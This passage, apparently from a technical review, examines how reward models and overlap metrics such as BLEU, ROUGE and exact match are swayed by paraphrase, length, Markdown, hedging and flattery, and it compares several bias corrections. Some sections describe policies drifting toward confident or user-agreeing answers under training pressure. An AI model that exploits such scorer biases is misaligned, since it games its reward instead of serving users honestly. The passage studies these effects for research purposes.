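The paraphrase row is the most relevant to everyday use. A loss of 8 to 16 points is large, but part of it may reflect real changes in the quality of the responses. Llama 3 70B wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers checked only a small number by hand. If one precise phrase made a response the better of the two, a careless paraphrase could have removed that advantage.

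That doubt doesn't apply to the results far below 50%. In the code test, a comment saying "bad" followed each line of the correct program, and one saying "good" followed each line of the faulty one. Comments don't affect what a program does, but the smaller Skywork model scored the faulty program higher in 78% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In another test, the researchers rewrote the prompt in a simple letter cipher and explained how to read it. The accuracy of one 8-billion-parameter reward model, GRM-Llama3-8B, fell from 92% to 28%. Both tests were designed to trick the models, though, so they are weak evidence of how often a reward model would misjudge an ordinary rewording.

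The same change can also lower one model's accuracy and raise another's. Typing errors lowered the larger Skywork model's accuracy by 17 points but raised that of another model, QRM-Llama3.1-8B, from 75% to 81%. The reward model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs no longer ranked first under 18 of the 28 changes. Some changes barely affected accuracy but moved the raw scores a lot, which matters to anyone who uses the scores instead of the ranking.

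The way a reward model computes its score also affects how well it handles paraphrases. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared the usual design, which adds a linear head, with an *implicit reward model*. The implicit kind has no head. Its reward depends on how much likelihood a trained language model π gives a response compared with the same model before training, π_ref:

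r(x, y) = β × log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Here β is a fixed positive number. The likelihood of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so training that raises one response's reward can leave a paraphrase's reward unchanged or lower it. A linear head computes the reward from the network's internal representation of the whole text, which tends to be similar for texts with similar meanings. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from six language models. The models with a linear head were usually more accurate on paraphrased and translated responses, though the implicit ones did as well or better when the subject changed to maths or code. UltraRM has a linear head and was trained partly on the same data, so it has the more reliable design for paraphrases, but neither study tested it.

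### Training for stable scores

Wu and colleagues also tried to make a reward model less sensitive to wording. They took responses with human ratings, had Llama 3 70B paraphrase each one, and trained the model to minimise

(r(x, y) − s)² + α × (r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))²

where s is the human rating, ỹ is the paraphrase and α is 10. The first term pulls the score towards the rating, and the second penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The table compares this model with one trained without the second term. Losses are in percentage points, averaged over all the changes that apply to each section of RewardBench.

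| Section | Loss, standard | Loss, new | Accuracy after changes, standard (%) | Accuracy after changes, new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 15.3 | 7.9 | 78.3 | 82.6 |
| Chat Hard | 16.6 | 8.7 | 54.1 | 57.7 |
| Safety | 9.2 | 5.8 | 75.3 | 73.1 |
| Reasoning | 20.7 | 15.8 | 65.9 | 69.1 |

The remedy raised accuracy on the altered Chat Hard pairs by only 3.6 points. The gap in accuracy between unaltered and altered pairs shrank by roughly half, but more than half of that improvement came from a drop in accuracy on the unaltered pairs, from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the altered pairs is the better measure, because a model that gave every response the same score would have no gap and still be useless.

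The loss from paraphrasing alone fell from 5.0 to 1.4 points on Chat and from 11.8 to 3.9 on Safety, but it barely fell on Chat Hard and rose slightly on Reasoning. Most of the gain on Chat Hard came from changes the model hadn't trained on, so the extra term seems to reduce sensitivity to surface details in general. The term helps less with pairs in which a small difference in wording makes one response better.

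## Short answers and long answers

Unlike rewording, lengthening an answer should sometimes change its score, because the extra words may contain something the reader wanted, though they may also be padding. How exact match and the overlap scores respond to length follows directly from their formulas.

The table compares candidates with a reference of 20 different words. The first two candidates copy only the beginning of the reference, and the last two copy all of it and then add words it doesn't contain.

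| Candidate | Exact match | ROUGE-1 recall | ROUGE-1 F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 5 words | 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| First 10 words | 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| All 20 words | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| All 20, plus 20 others | 0 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| All 20, plus 60 others | 0 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.24 |

Exact match gives zero to any answer that differs from the reference, even if the added words are useful. In maths, the program usually compares only the text in the answer box, so the length of the working doesn't affect the score.

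Adding words to a candidate never lowers its ROUGE recall, but F1 falls when the candidate is too short or too long. A candidate that contains only half of the reference has an F1 of 0.67, the same as one that contains the whole reference plus an equal number of extra words.

BLEU penalizes short candidates more than long ones. If a ten-word candidate has perfect precision against a twenty-word reference, its score equals the brevity penalty, e^(1 − 20/10) = e^(−1), or about 0.37. Long candidates get no brevity penalty, but their extra words lower precision. A candidate a quarter as long as the reference scores 0.05 even with perfect precision, while one four times as long that contains the whole reference scores 0.24.

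All of this depends on the reference having a sensible length. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU agreed less with Chatbot Arena users when the gap in length between references and responses was larger (a correlation of −0.78). Claude's references were only 1.6 times as long as the responses, which may be why they worked better than Gemini's much longer ones. The correlation is probably based on only nine points, one for each model that wrote references, and those models also differ in quality.

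Chang and colleagues suspect that longer texts accumulate unmatched n-grams, which obscure the differences that matter. BLEU's brevity penalty may also contribute. If two responses have 100 and 120 words and the reference has 160, the penalty favours the longer response by a factor of 1.3. With a 450-word reference, the factor is 2.1, which can outweigh a large difference in precision. As references get longer, BLEU comes closer to always picking the longer response. When Chang and colleagues tested the brevity penalty and the n-gram precision separately, neither agreed well with users.

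A reward model's formula has no term for length, so any preference for longer or shorter responses comes from its training data. Chatbot Arena's users preferred the longer response in 65.1% of pairs. A model trained on pairs with the same split could lower its average loss from 0.69 to 0.65 just by scoring the longer response 0.62 higher, without learning anything else about quality.

### Length in the summary experiments

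Stiennon and colleagues kept their summaries within a narrow range of lengths, but their reward models were still biased towards longer ones. The evidence comes from small edits that labellers made to improve summaries. When an edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model scored the edited version higher 62.6% of the time, while people preferred it 76.4% of the time. An appendix gives slightly different figures, 66.0% and 76.2%, and also reports that when an edit made the summary longer, the rates were almost the same, at 89.2% for the model and 88.6% for people.

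People preferred the lengthening edits by about 12 points, compared with 23 for the reward model. The human preference may be reasonable, since a lengthening edit often adds a missing fact, but the reward model's additional 11 points or so are harder to defend.

Length also explains part of the success of training with human feedback, because the models trained that way wrote longer summaries. The researchers estimated how much with a logistic regression on the labellers' choices, which amounts to

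P(A preferred to B) = σ(q_A − q_B + b × log(length of A / length of B))

Here q_A and q_B are the qualities of the two systems, and b is the effect of length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and leaves an estimate of how often people would prefer A at the same length. With this correction, the larger model's win rate against the reference summaries was 65%, about 5 points lower than without it. Length accounted for about a third of its lead over a model of the same size trained only to imitate summaries.

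That third may be deserved. Labellers also rated the summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence, and the feedback-trained models gained most on coverage. With a limit of 48 tokens, it makes sense to use more of the space to cover more of the post. Labellers preferred the longer summary only 54% to 57% of the time, so they weren't simply choosing by length.

### Newer models and verbose answers

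School maths problems allow a cleaner test, because a correct solution stays correct when it is padded. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B attempt problems from GSM8K 100 times each, then picked one correct and one wrong solution to each problem. The correct solutions averaged 171 words and the wrong ones 184. The same model then lengthened the correct solutions to an average of 477 words without changing the answers. The table shows how often five reward models scored the correct solution above the wrong one.

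| Reward model | Concise correct solution (%) | Verbose correct solution (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen (0.6 billion) | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen (8 billion) | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| Skywork-Llama (8 billion) | 75.2 | 67.7 |
| AllenAI-Llama (8 billion) | 81.2 | 56.2 |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones when they were about equally long. It got 83.7% by scoring the longer text higher, and the longer text was always the correct one in this test.

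The four newer models have the opposite problem. For AllenAI's model, padding alone changed the verdict from right to wrong on at least a quarter of the problems. Fein and colleagues point out that the developers had curated their training data to remove the preference for long responses, and conclude that this went too far. Llama may have caused some of the drop by introducing mistakes while padding the solutions, but that seems unlikely to explain a loss of 25 points.

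On RewardBench 2, a successor to RewardBench, all four newer models still tended to give longer responses higher scores, with rank correlations between length and score of 0.27 to 0.47. DeBERTa's was 0.61. So a model can penalise padding in a maths solution and still tend to score longer texts higher. These correlations don't prove a bias towards length, because they mix responses to many different prompts and the better responses may have been longer.

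Training with a recent reward model doesn't always make responses longer either. Chang and colleagues trained three language models in different ways and measured their average output in tokens:

| Language model | Imitating references | Raising a Skywork reward | Raising BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7 billion) | 947 | 554 | 686 |
| Qwen2.5 (3 billion) | 1,260 | 702 | 922 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 675 | 764 | 578 |

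Using the reward model led to the shortest responses for both Qwen models and the longest for Llama. In the training runs that used a score, responses were cut off at 512 tokens, which may itself have favoured short ones.

### When people want the longer answer

Fein and colleagues accept that a reward model may take length into account, but length alone should never make a wrong answer score higher than a right one. This condition works for maths, but advice about a first date has no correct answer, and a longer reply may be better because it covers more.

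Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, reject the assumption that people always prefer longer responses, and propose a length correction that adapts to the case instead of treating all length as an error. This seems right, since a question about the year of a treaty needs a shorter answer than a request for a lesson plan.

The news summaries that Stiennon and colleagues collected show that the value of extra length depends heavily on what the extra words contain. Labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average of 6.23 out of 7, compared with 5.54 for the reference summaries. The three sentences were about 50% longer, at 475 characters against 314. A regression estimated that they would score 5.68 at the references' length, so length accounts for about four fifths of the difference in scores.

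The labellers had good reasons besides length for preferring the article's opening to the reference. The researchers looked at 20 cases in which that preference was strong. In 13 of them the reference had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. A correction that removed the whole effect of length would also have removed some of the preference that came from these faults.

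The benefit of extra length also varied between writers. An additional 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.87 points for the larger feedback-trained model, whose summaries averaged only 175 characters, but 0.14 points for the much longer references. Adjusting scores by the same amount per character would therefore be wrong for at least one of them.

### Penalties and regressions

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per character:

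corrected score = r(x, y) − α × length of y

Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested this penalty with α = 0.001, or one point per 1,000 characters. Its severity depends on the scale of the reward model's scores. On RewardBench 2, better responses outscored worse ones by an average of 10.7 points under the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen model and 2.8 under AllenAI's, so the same penalty would weigh nearly four times as heavily on AllenAI's scores.

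A more flexible method, locally weighted regression, uses the rewards of responses of similar length to estimate how much of a reward is due to length, then subtracts that amount. Shinoda and colleagues compared both corrections with their own, which finds neurons in the reward model whose values rise or fall with length or with one of four other surface features, and replaces those values with their medians. The table gives the percentage of pairs that the reward model FsfairX ranked correctly. The better response has the more elaborate style in RM-Bench's easy pairs and the less elaborate style in its hard pairs.

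| Correction | RewardBench, better response longer | RewardBench, better response shorter | RM-Bench, easy | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 77.9 | 88.4 | 49.8 |
| Length penalty | 93.5 | 85.1 | 82.4 | 59.6 |
| Local regression | 93.5 | 86.0 | 59.6 | 80.1 |
| Neuron editing | 95.3 | 78.0 | 89.0 | 49.0 |

On RewardBench, both length corrections gain 7 or 8 points when the better response is shorter and lose less than 2 when it is longer. But on RM-Bench, local regression overcorrects and reverses the bias, so the model becomes much better at recognising a good response when it is the plainer one. The average over all of RM-Bench's pairs does not show this reversal, because it is 71.3% both before and after the correction. Neuron editing does not overcorrect there, but it hardly changes this reward model's results.

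Whether a language model trained with the corrected scores improves depends on the measure. Shinoda and colleagues used a second reward model, GRM, to choose the training responses for Llama 3 8B, then had GPT-4 Turbo compare the trained model's responses with GPT-4 Turbo's own. The length penalty made the trained model's responses 28% shorter and lowered their win rate from 47.5% to 40.2%. But the length-controlled win rate, which estimates the result at equal lengths, rose from 37.5% to 44.5%. Neither win rate shows whether the lost length was padding, so the two results don't settle whether the shorter responses were better.

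Local regression can also leave reward correlated with length among responses to the same prompt, which is a problem when an evaluator uses the score to choose among them. Fein and colleagues tested this with best-of-n, which means drawing n responses (here 64) and keeping the one with the highest score. Across all prompts together, local regression cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04, but among responses to the same prompt the average rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. The three Skywork models had tended to score longer responses to a prompt slightly higher, but after the correction they tended to score shorter ones higher.

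This can happen because prompts differ in the length they call for and in the offset they add to every reward. If the prompts with long answers also have large offsets, pooling the data makes length look more valuable than it is. The regression's length correction is then too large for comparing two answers to the same prompt. On maths problems, the overcorrection lowered AllenAI's best-of-64 accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%.

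### Comparing texts of similar length

Evaluators can compare only responses of similar length, which avoids having to estimate the effect of length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with AdapAlpaca, which matches each response with a reference response from the same length interval, so neither gains from being longer. But the comparison no longer measures whether a system chose a suitable length. A system that answers every question with an essay would be compared with other essays, and could do well even if users wanted one line.

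Developers can apply the same idea to training data. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (2025) describes a reward model trained on two kinds of artificial response pairs, some with similar content but different lengths and others with similar lengths but different content. The first kind trains the model to give little weight to length alone, and the second trains it to recognize differences in quality that length can't explain. The paper reports that this method reduced length bias and that language models trained with the reward model gave more concise responses.

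### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues correct a finished reward model without retraining it. They take the list of internal values, h, that the network passes to its linear head, and average it separately over verbose and concise correct solutions. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that separates long solutions from short ones. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

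h_new = h − (p · h) p

The head multiplies h by its weights w, so the reward changes by −(w · p)(p · h). This lowers the scores of verbose texts if the model rewards verbosity (w · p is positive) and raises them if the model penalises it (w · p is negative). An ordinary length penalty always favours shorter texts, so it would make the newer models' bias worse.

For AllenAI's model, accuracy with verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while accuracy with concise ones stayed at about 82%. DeBERTa's accuracy with verbose solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%. This is also a kind of success, because the high figure had come from length rather than skill at maths. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

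The practical gain is smaller than these figures suggest. In the best-of-64 test on maths problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%, but the whole improvement came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%. The four newer models averaged 69.4% both before and after. Candidates from one language model probably differ less in length than the artificial solutions did, so the bias could do less harm. The direction may not work for other kinds of text, and for open-ended prompts the researchers computed a new one from the longest and shortest responses.

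### Overshooting during training

Adding a length term to the reward in training is riskier, because the model's responses change as it learns. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 model, describes a length term that discouraged correct answers. The developers sampled a group of answers to each problem. A wrong answer got a reward of 0, and a correct one got 1 if it was no longer than the median correct answer and 0.5 if it was longer.

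This can teach the model to avoid long correct answers, even though they still score higher than wrong ones. This kind of training compares each reward with the group's average, making answers above it more likely and answers below it less likely. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are correct, six short ones with a reward of 1 and six long ones with a reward of 0.5. The average is (6 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/16, or 0.56, so the long correct answers become less likely. If only 8 of the 16 are correct, again half of them long, the average is 0.375 and the long correct answers become more likely. With these rewards and an even split between short and long, the problem starts when more than two thirds of the answers are correct, so it gets worse as the model improves. The developers' remedy still favors short correct answers but never makes long correct ones less likely.

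Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found a less obvious drawback of penalizing length. They trained a small Llama model to increase its score from a Skywork reward model, minus a length penalty of 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens. With the largest penalty, the average response shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, but accuracy on TriviaQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%. The model's average stated confidence rose from 80% to 84%, and its confidence became a worse guide to whether it was right. None of these changes occurred when the model was trained without the penalty.

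Lamparth and colleagues argue that training to raise the score had begun to favor confident answers instead of long ones. Short answers may also leave less room for working out a fact or admitting doubt, which would explain why the multiple-choice results held up. Either way, making responses a sixth shorter was not worth losing 15 points of accuracy on TriviaQA.

Length is tied to other qualities as well. The same researchers studied 14,375 replies by eight language models to Reddit posts by people whom other users had judged to be at fault. Replies that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a penalty on length could favour telling people they had done nothing wrong. This remains only a risk, because the models in the training experiment didn't become measurably more likely to agree with users.

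A fixed benchmark can't rule out such side effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that a successful correction and a harmful one can have identical results on a fixed set of responses, even if the evaluator knows each response's true quality. They recommend using the corrected score for best-of-n or a short training run, then checking how the accuracy, length and confidence of the responses have changed. They reviewed 30 published corrections for length and other biases, and none was published with enough of these results to show that it had worked without side effects.

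## How formatting and tone change the score

Chatbots often add headings, bullet points, bold type and emojis, and they can sound confident, doubtful or flattering. Formatting and tone can change reward model, word overlap and exact match scores even when the facts stay the same.

### Dates, bullets and exact match

The usual SQuAD clean-up deletes the punctuation on an American keyboard, including the asterisks that mark bold and the hyphen that often starts a list item. It keeps other symbols, such as emojis and round bullets, and it doesn't convert dates to a standard format. The table compares six candidates with the reference "4 July 1776".

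| Candidate | After clean-up | Exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `**4 July 1776**` | 4 july 1776 | 1 | 1.00 |
| • 4 July 1776 | • 4 july 1776 | 0 | 0.86 |
| July 4, 1776 | july 4 1776 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4th July 1776 | 4th july 1776 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 1776-07-04 | 17760704 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 July 1767 | 4 july 1767 | 0 | 0.67 |

Only the last candidate is wrong, but exact match also rejects four of the five correct ones. Token F1 scores the candidate with the wrong year as high as "4th July 1776" and higher than the all-digit date.

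Numbers cause similar problems. "1,000" matches "1000" because the clean-up removes the comma, but "1 000" doesn't. The range "1914-1918" doesn't match if the candidate uses an en dash instead of a hyphen, because the clean-up deletes only the hyphen.

A program could convert all dates to one format before comparing them, but it would have to guess whether 4/7/1776 means 4 July, as in Britain, or 7 April, as in the United States. It's simpler to ask for a particular format in the prompt, although a model that doesn't use that format then loses the point, as it does in maths when it leaves out the answer box.

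### Layout and word overlap

The effect of markup on an overlap score depends on how the program splits text into words. The table gives the BLEU score of the correct treaty sentence with two words in bold, `The treaty was signed in **Paris** in **1783**.`, measured against the same sentence in plain text. It covers three ways of splitting and includes the score of the plain sentence with the wrong year, 1793, for comparison.

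| How the program splits text | Right year, two words in bold | Wrong year, no bold |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes punctuation first | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Splits only at spaces | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Treats each punctuation mark as a word | 0.25 | 0.75 |

In the last row, the asterisks add eight "words" that the reference lacks and break up every run containing "Paris" or "1783".

Shared markup can also raise a score. The list items `- **Cost**: high` and `- **Speed**: low` have no word in common, but if each punctuation mark counts as a word, six of the eight words in each item match and their ROUGE-1 F1 is 0.75. Some credit for layout is fair when the user asked for it, as with the JSON reply that got a higher BLEU score in Chang and colleagues' example. Otherwise it's safer to strip the markup from both texts before scoring.

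### Correctness against style in RM-Bench

To measure how style affects reward models, *RM-Bench* uses 1,327 prompts, each with a correct and an incorrect response. For the chat prompts, the researchers had GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own correct answers, and people checked the results. For maths and code, they sampled several answers from GPT-4o and kept one correct and one incorrect answer.

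Each response comes in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown (the markup for headings, lists and bold type). Pairing each version of the correct response with each version of the incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three *easy* comparisons the correct response has the more elaborate style, in the three *normal* ones the styles are the same, and in the three *hard* ones the incorrect response is more elaborate. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) points out that a reward model that scores content should do well on all three kinds, while one that relies on length or Markdown should do well only on the easy comparisons.

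| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| One that looks only at style | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 92.8 | 79.7 | 52.4 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model had the best average when the benchmark came out in 2024, but it scored below chance on the hard pairs, and that score would have been even lower without the safety prompts. It scored 28.4% on hard maths pairs and 30.7% on hard code pairs, and its published averages imply at most about 40% on hard chat pairs.

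INF-ORM is about nine times as large and ranked first on RewardBench in December 2025, but Shinoda and colleagues found that it had almost the same gap between easy and hard pairs. SOLAR has a slight bias the other way, towards plain responses.

The hard pairs don't isolate the effect of formatting, though. The correct chat responses average 40 tokens in the short style, 351 in detailed plain text and 423 with Markdown, so most of the difference between the styles is length. GPT-4o was supposed to make the plain-text versions by removing only the markup, but it probably removed some content too, because the correct responses to safety prompts shrank from 385 tokens to 172.

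### How a few examples teach a taste for lists

A cleaner test changes one feature at a time. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took responses that contained a feature such as bold type, removed it, and checked which version each scorer preferred. They used 200 pairs per feature and counted a tie as half a win. The table shows the win rate, in per cent, of the version with the feature.

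| Scorer | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (LLM judge) | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 |

GPT-4 Turbo favoured every format tested, but the reward models' preferences were quite different. OffsetBias is FsfairX with extra training against several known biases. That training reduced the model's preference for bold type but increased its preference for lists, which the training hadn't targeted.

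Zhang and colleagues also studied where these preferences come from. They trained a reward model on 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, with the formats under study filtered out, and it preferred lists 51% of the time. Then they added pairs whose responses differed only in that the preferred one had a list. Adding about 500 of these pairs, or 0.7% of the data, raised the preference for lists to 77.5%, and adding about 100, or 0.14%, raised it to 71.5%. For bold type, adding 0.7% raised the preference from 57.5% to 88%.

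This small number of examples is enough because only the lists explain the labels in those pairs, so the reward model can lower its loss on them only by scoring lists higher. The filtered data contain no counterexamples. The experiment shows that a reward model can easily learn to favor lists, but it doesn't show how often this happens with ordinary preference data, which are messier.

*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) repeated the experiment with 0.7% bold and 1.4% list examples together. A standard reward model then preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5%. Filtering out the biased examples reduced the effect but substantially lowered accuracy on RewardBench.

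### When readers like the layout too

One could reply that people like readable layout, and a reward model is supposed to learn what people like. A numbered list of steps, for example, is easier to follow than a paragraph.

It seems too strict to require, as Zhang and colleagues do, that an unbiased reward model choose the formatted version about half the time. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined 2,500 pairs from the data behind several Skywork reward models. When only one response had a list, people chose it 65.5% of the time. If the list alone explained those choices, a reward model that learned the rate perfectly would score the list version slightly higher. It would then choose the list in every pair where everything else was equal, because any lead decides the comparison. A win rate of 98% therefore shows which version a reward model prefers,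 but not how much weight it puts on the format.

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared reward models' choices with people's. They had GPT-4o rewrite responses to strengthen one feature while keeping the rest about the same, and three people voted on each of 100 pairs per feature. The reward models chose lists about as often as people did, roughly nine times in ten, and disagreed with the majority vote on 12.6% of those pairs. For jargon and for vague claims, they disagreed with the majority on more than half of the pairs.

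Even the 12.6% disagreement rate is only somewhat lower than chance would produce. Two judges who each choose the list in 90% of pairs, independently and at random, would disagree on 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of them. The reward models seem to have learned that people usually like lists, but not much about when people don't.

The researchers then trained the reward models on new pairs of responses in which the worse one had the unwanted feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by 17.1 points for jargon and 22.8 for vagueness. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, so the training had removed a preference for lists that people shared.

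To tell whether a reward model shares people's preferences or is using a shortcut, an evaluator needs to compare its choice with people's on each pair of responses. Similar overall rates aren't enough. The reward models chose flattering responses about as often as people did, or slightly less, but disagreed with people on 40.6% of the pairs. It also helps to give the worse answer the better layout. If people then switch to the plain answer and the reward model doesn't, the model is using layout as a shortcut.

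It is unclear how much people like formatting. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) compared Markdown with plain prose that had the same content. Four of five LLM judges chose Markdown in 73% to 97% of pairs, while two human annotators chose it in 57%. Soumik takes this to confirm that the judges' preference is a bias and that Markdown isn't really easier to read, but the human figure comes from only 60 judgements and has a margin of error of about 13 points.

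The 57% is also closer to Bharadwaj and colleagues' nine in ten than it seems, because they counted majority votes. If each person chooses the list 80% of the time, a majority of three people chooses it about 90% of the time.

### Hedging, agreement and familiar phrasing

Hedging is harder to treat as purely a matter of style, because it conveys uncertainty about the answer. Fein and colleagues argue that if a reward model can answer a question, it should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong answer last. They tested this on four sets of questions by adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before an answer.

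Across five reward models, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one wasn't. When both answers were wrong, all five models preferred the direct one.

ROUGE can also score a wrong answer above a hedged correct one, because extra words lower the F1 score. Against the reference "The answer is 1783", the hedged correct answer has seven extra words and a ROUGE-1 F1 of 0.53, while the wrong answer "The answer is 1793" gets 0.75.

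People also seem to dislike hedging, but only mildly. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, a 2026 report on 49,383 votes between chatbots, found that better-hedged responses did slightly worse, with an odds ratio of 0.91 per standard deviation. Other things equal, a response one standard deviation better hedged than its rival would win about 48% of the time. These figures are rough because a language model rated the hedging. The reward models' penalty for hedging, by contrast, was often large enough to rank a wrong answer first.

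Fein and colleagues reduced this penalty with the method they used for length, this time removing the direction that separates hedged from direct answers. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

The method did less well in a related test. The researchers added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers and measured how closely each reward model's preferred label correlated with whether the model could pick the right answer. Completely removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for the 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Qwen but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama, apparently because those directions held useful information in Skywork-Llama. Removing half as much helped Skywork-Qwen and didn't hurt Skywork-Llama.

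The correction couldn't reduce the reward models' tendency to agree with the user without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the models favored it in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions where they otherwise ranked the answers correctly.

The same study reports a newer kind of bias, towards the style of particular language models. For each response y to a prompt x, the researchers measured how likely a language model m found the text per byte, compared with the median of the other models on a panel of ten:

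Δs = s_m(y | x) − median of the others' scores, where s_m = log P_m(y | x) / bytes in y

A high value means the text is unusually typical of model m. The correlation between this value and the reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative, for some language models. By the researchers' rough measure, these larger correlations account for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the responses rank.

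Fein and colleagues didn't hold quality constant, so their evidence doesn't establish their claim that style contaminates the rewards. If one language model's typical responses are better, even a perfect reward model would show a correlation between style and reward.

### Editing the format bias out

Several 2026 papers try to correct a finished reward model without retraining it. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that turns a model's internal values into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They scored 500 pairs of responses with and without Markdown, then set to zero the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to Markdown, including one that responds to the asterisks around bold text.

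Across six reward models, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points on hard pairs but fell by 5.1 points on easy pairs and 1.0 on normal ones. The table shows the results for Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, along with those of a cruder method that subtracts the average difference between Markdown and plain text from the internal values.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
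| None | 88.9 | 74.9 | 47.3 | 70.3 |
| Ten features set to zero | 83.9 | 74.1 | 56.5 | 71.5 |
| Average difference subtracted | 20.8 | 54.0 | 81.5 | 52.1 |

The crude method mostly reversed the bias, as local regression did in the length tests, so its high score on hard pairs does not count as a success. Sun and colleagues' own method still leaves a 27-point gap between easy and hard pairs, although they write that it lets models judge on content alone. Some of that gap is probably due to length.

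The method also worked for politeness. Adding a few polite phrases to the worse responses lowered the Skywork model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the edit raised it to 66.0%.

Shinoda and colleagues' neuron editing, published in April 2026, helped less with formatting than the paper's abstract suggests. It barely changed FsfairX's results and raised GRM's accuracy on hard pairs only from 45.7% to 47.6%. Neither model's accuracy changed on RewardBench pairs that differed in their amount of bold text.

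Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, a paper from September, change only the weights w of the final linear head. For each of seven features, including length, formatting, confidence and flattery, they find a direction C in the internal values that varies with the feature, and remove part of the head's dependence on it:

w_new = w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C

Setting λ = 1 removes the whole component, as Fein and colleagues' method does. Liu and colleagues instead choose λ for each feature so that accuracy on ordinary preference pairs doesn't drop too far. For each new dataset, they then use the test responses, but not the human verdicts, to pick the features that seem to influence the scores most.

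The average accuracy of five reward models on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. The researchers also used real votes to build a test called Arena-StyleConflict. It contains 1,000 pairs in which the user preferred the shorter response, although the longer one was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much Markdown. Average accuracy on this test rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. That is a large gain, but the average is still only about chance, and three of the five models stayed below 46%.

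A low score on this test does not prove bias, because the test selects pairs by a single user's vote. Suppose 60% of people prefer the longer response in every pair. A scorer that always picks the response most people prefer would get 0%, since the test keeps only pairs where the user chose the shorter one. A reward model could raise its score just by favouring short, plain responses. Also reporting accuracy on pairs where users chose the longer response would show whether an edit had raised the score this way.

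## How closely each score follows human judgement

Stiennon and colleagues found that their reward models agreed with human judgements on 62% of pairs, while ROUGE, which measures word overlap, did no better than chance on the same pairs. Chang and colleagues found that BLEU, another word-overlap measure, agreed with people 74.2% of the time, only a few points below a strong reward model. Both results can be right, because the two groups used different texts, references and judges. In a larger test on long answers, ROUGE and ordinary reward models performed about the same, and neither did well.

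### Long answers judged against a reference

*LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,618 questions that need an answer of at least a paragraph, and 7,323 pairs of answers. The 1,026 English questions come from Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and the 592 Chinese ones come from exam papers. The reference answer for each question is the top-ranked Reddit answer or the examiners' model answer. The researchers dropped any reference that either of two annotators found inadequate.

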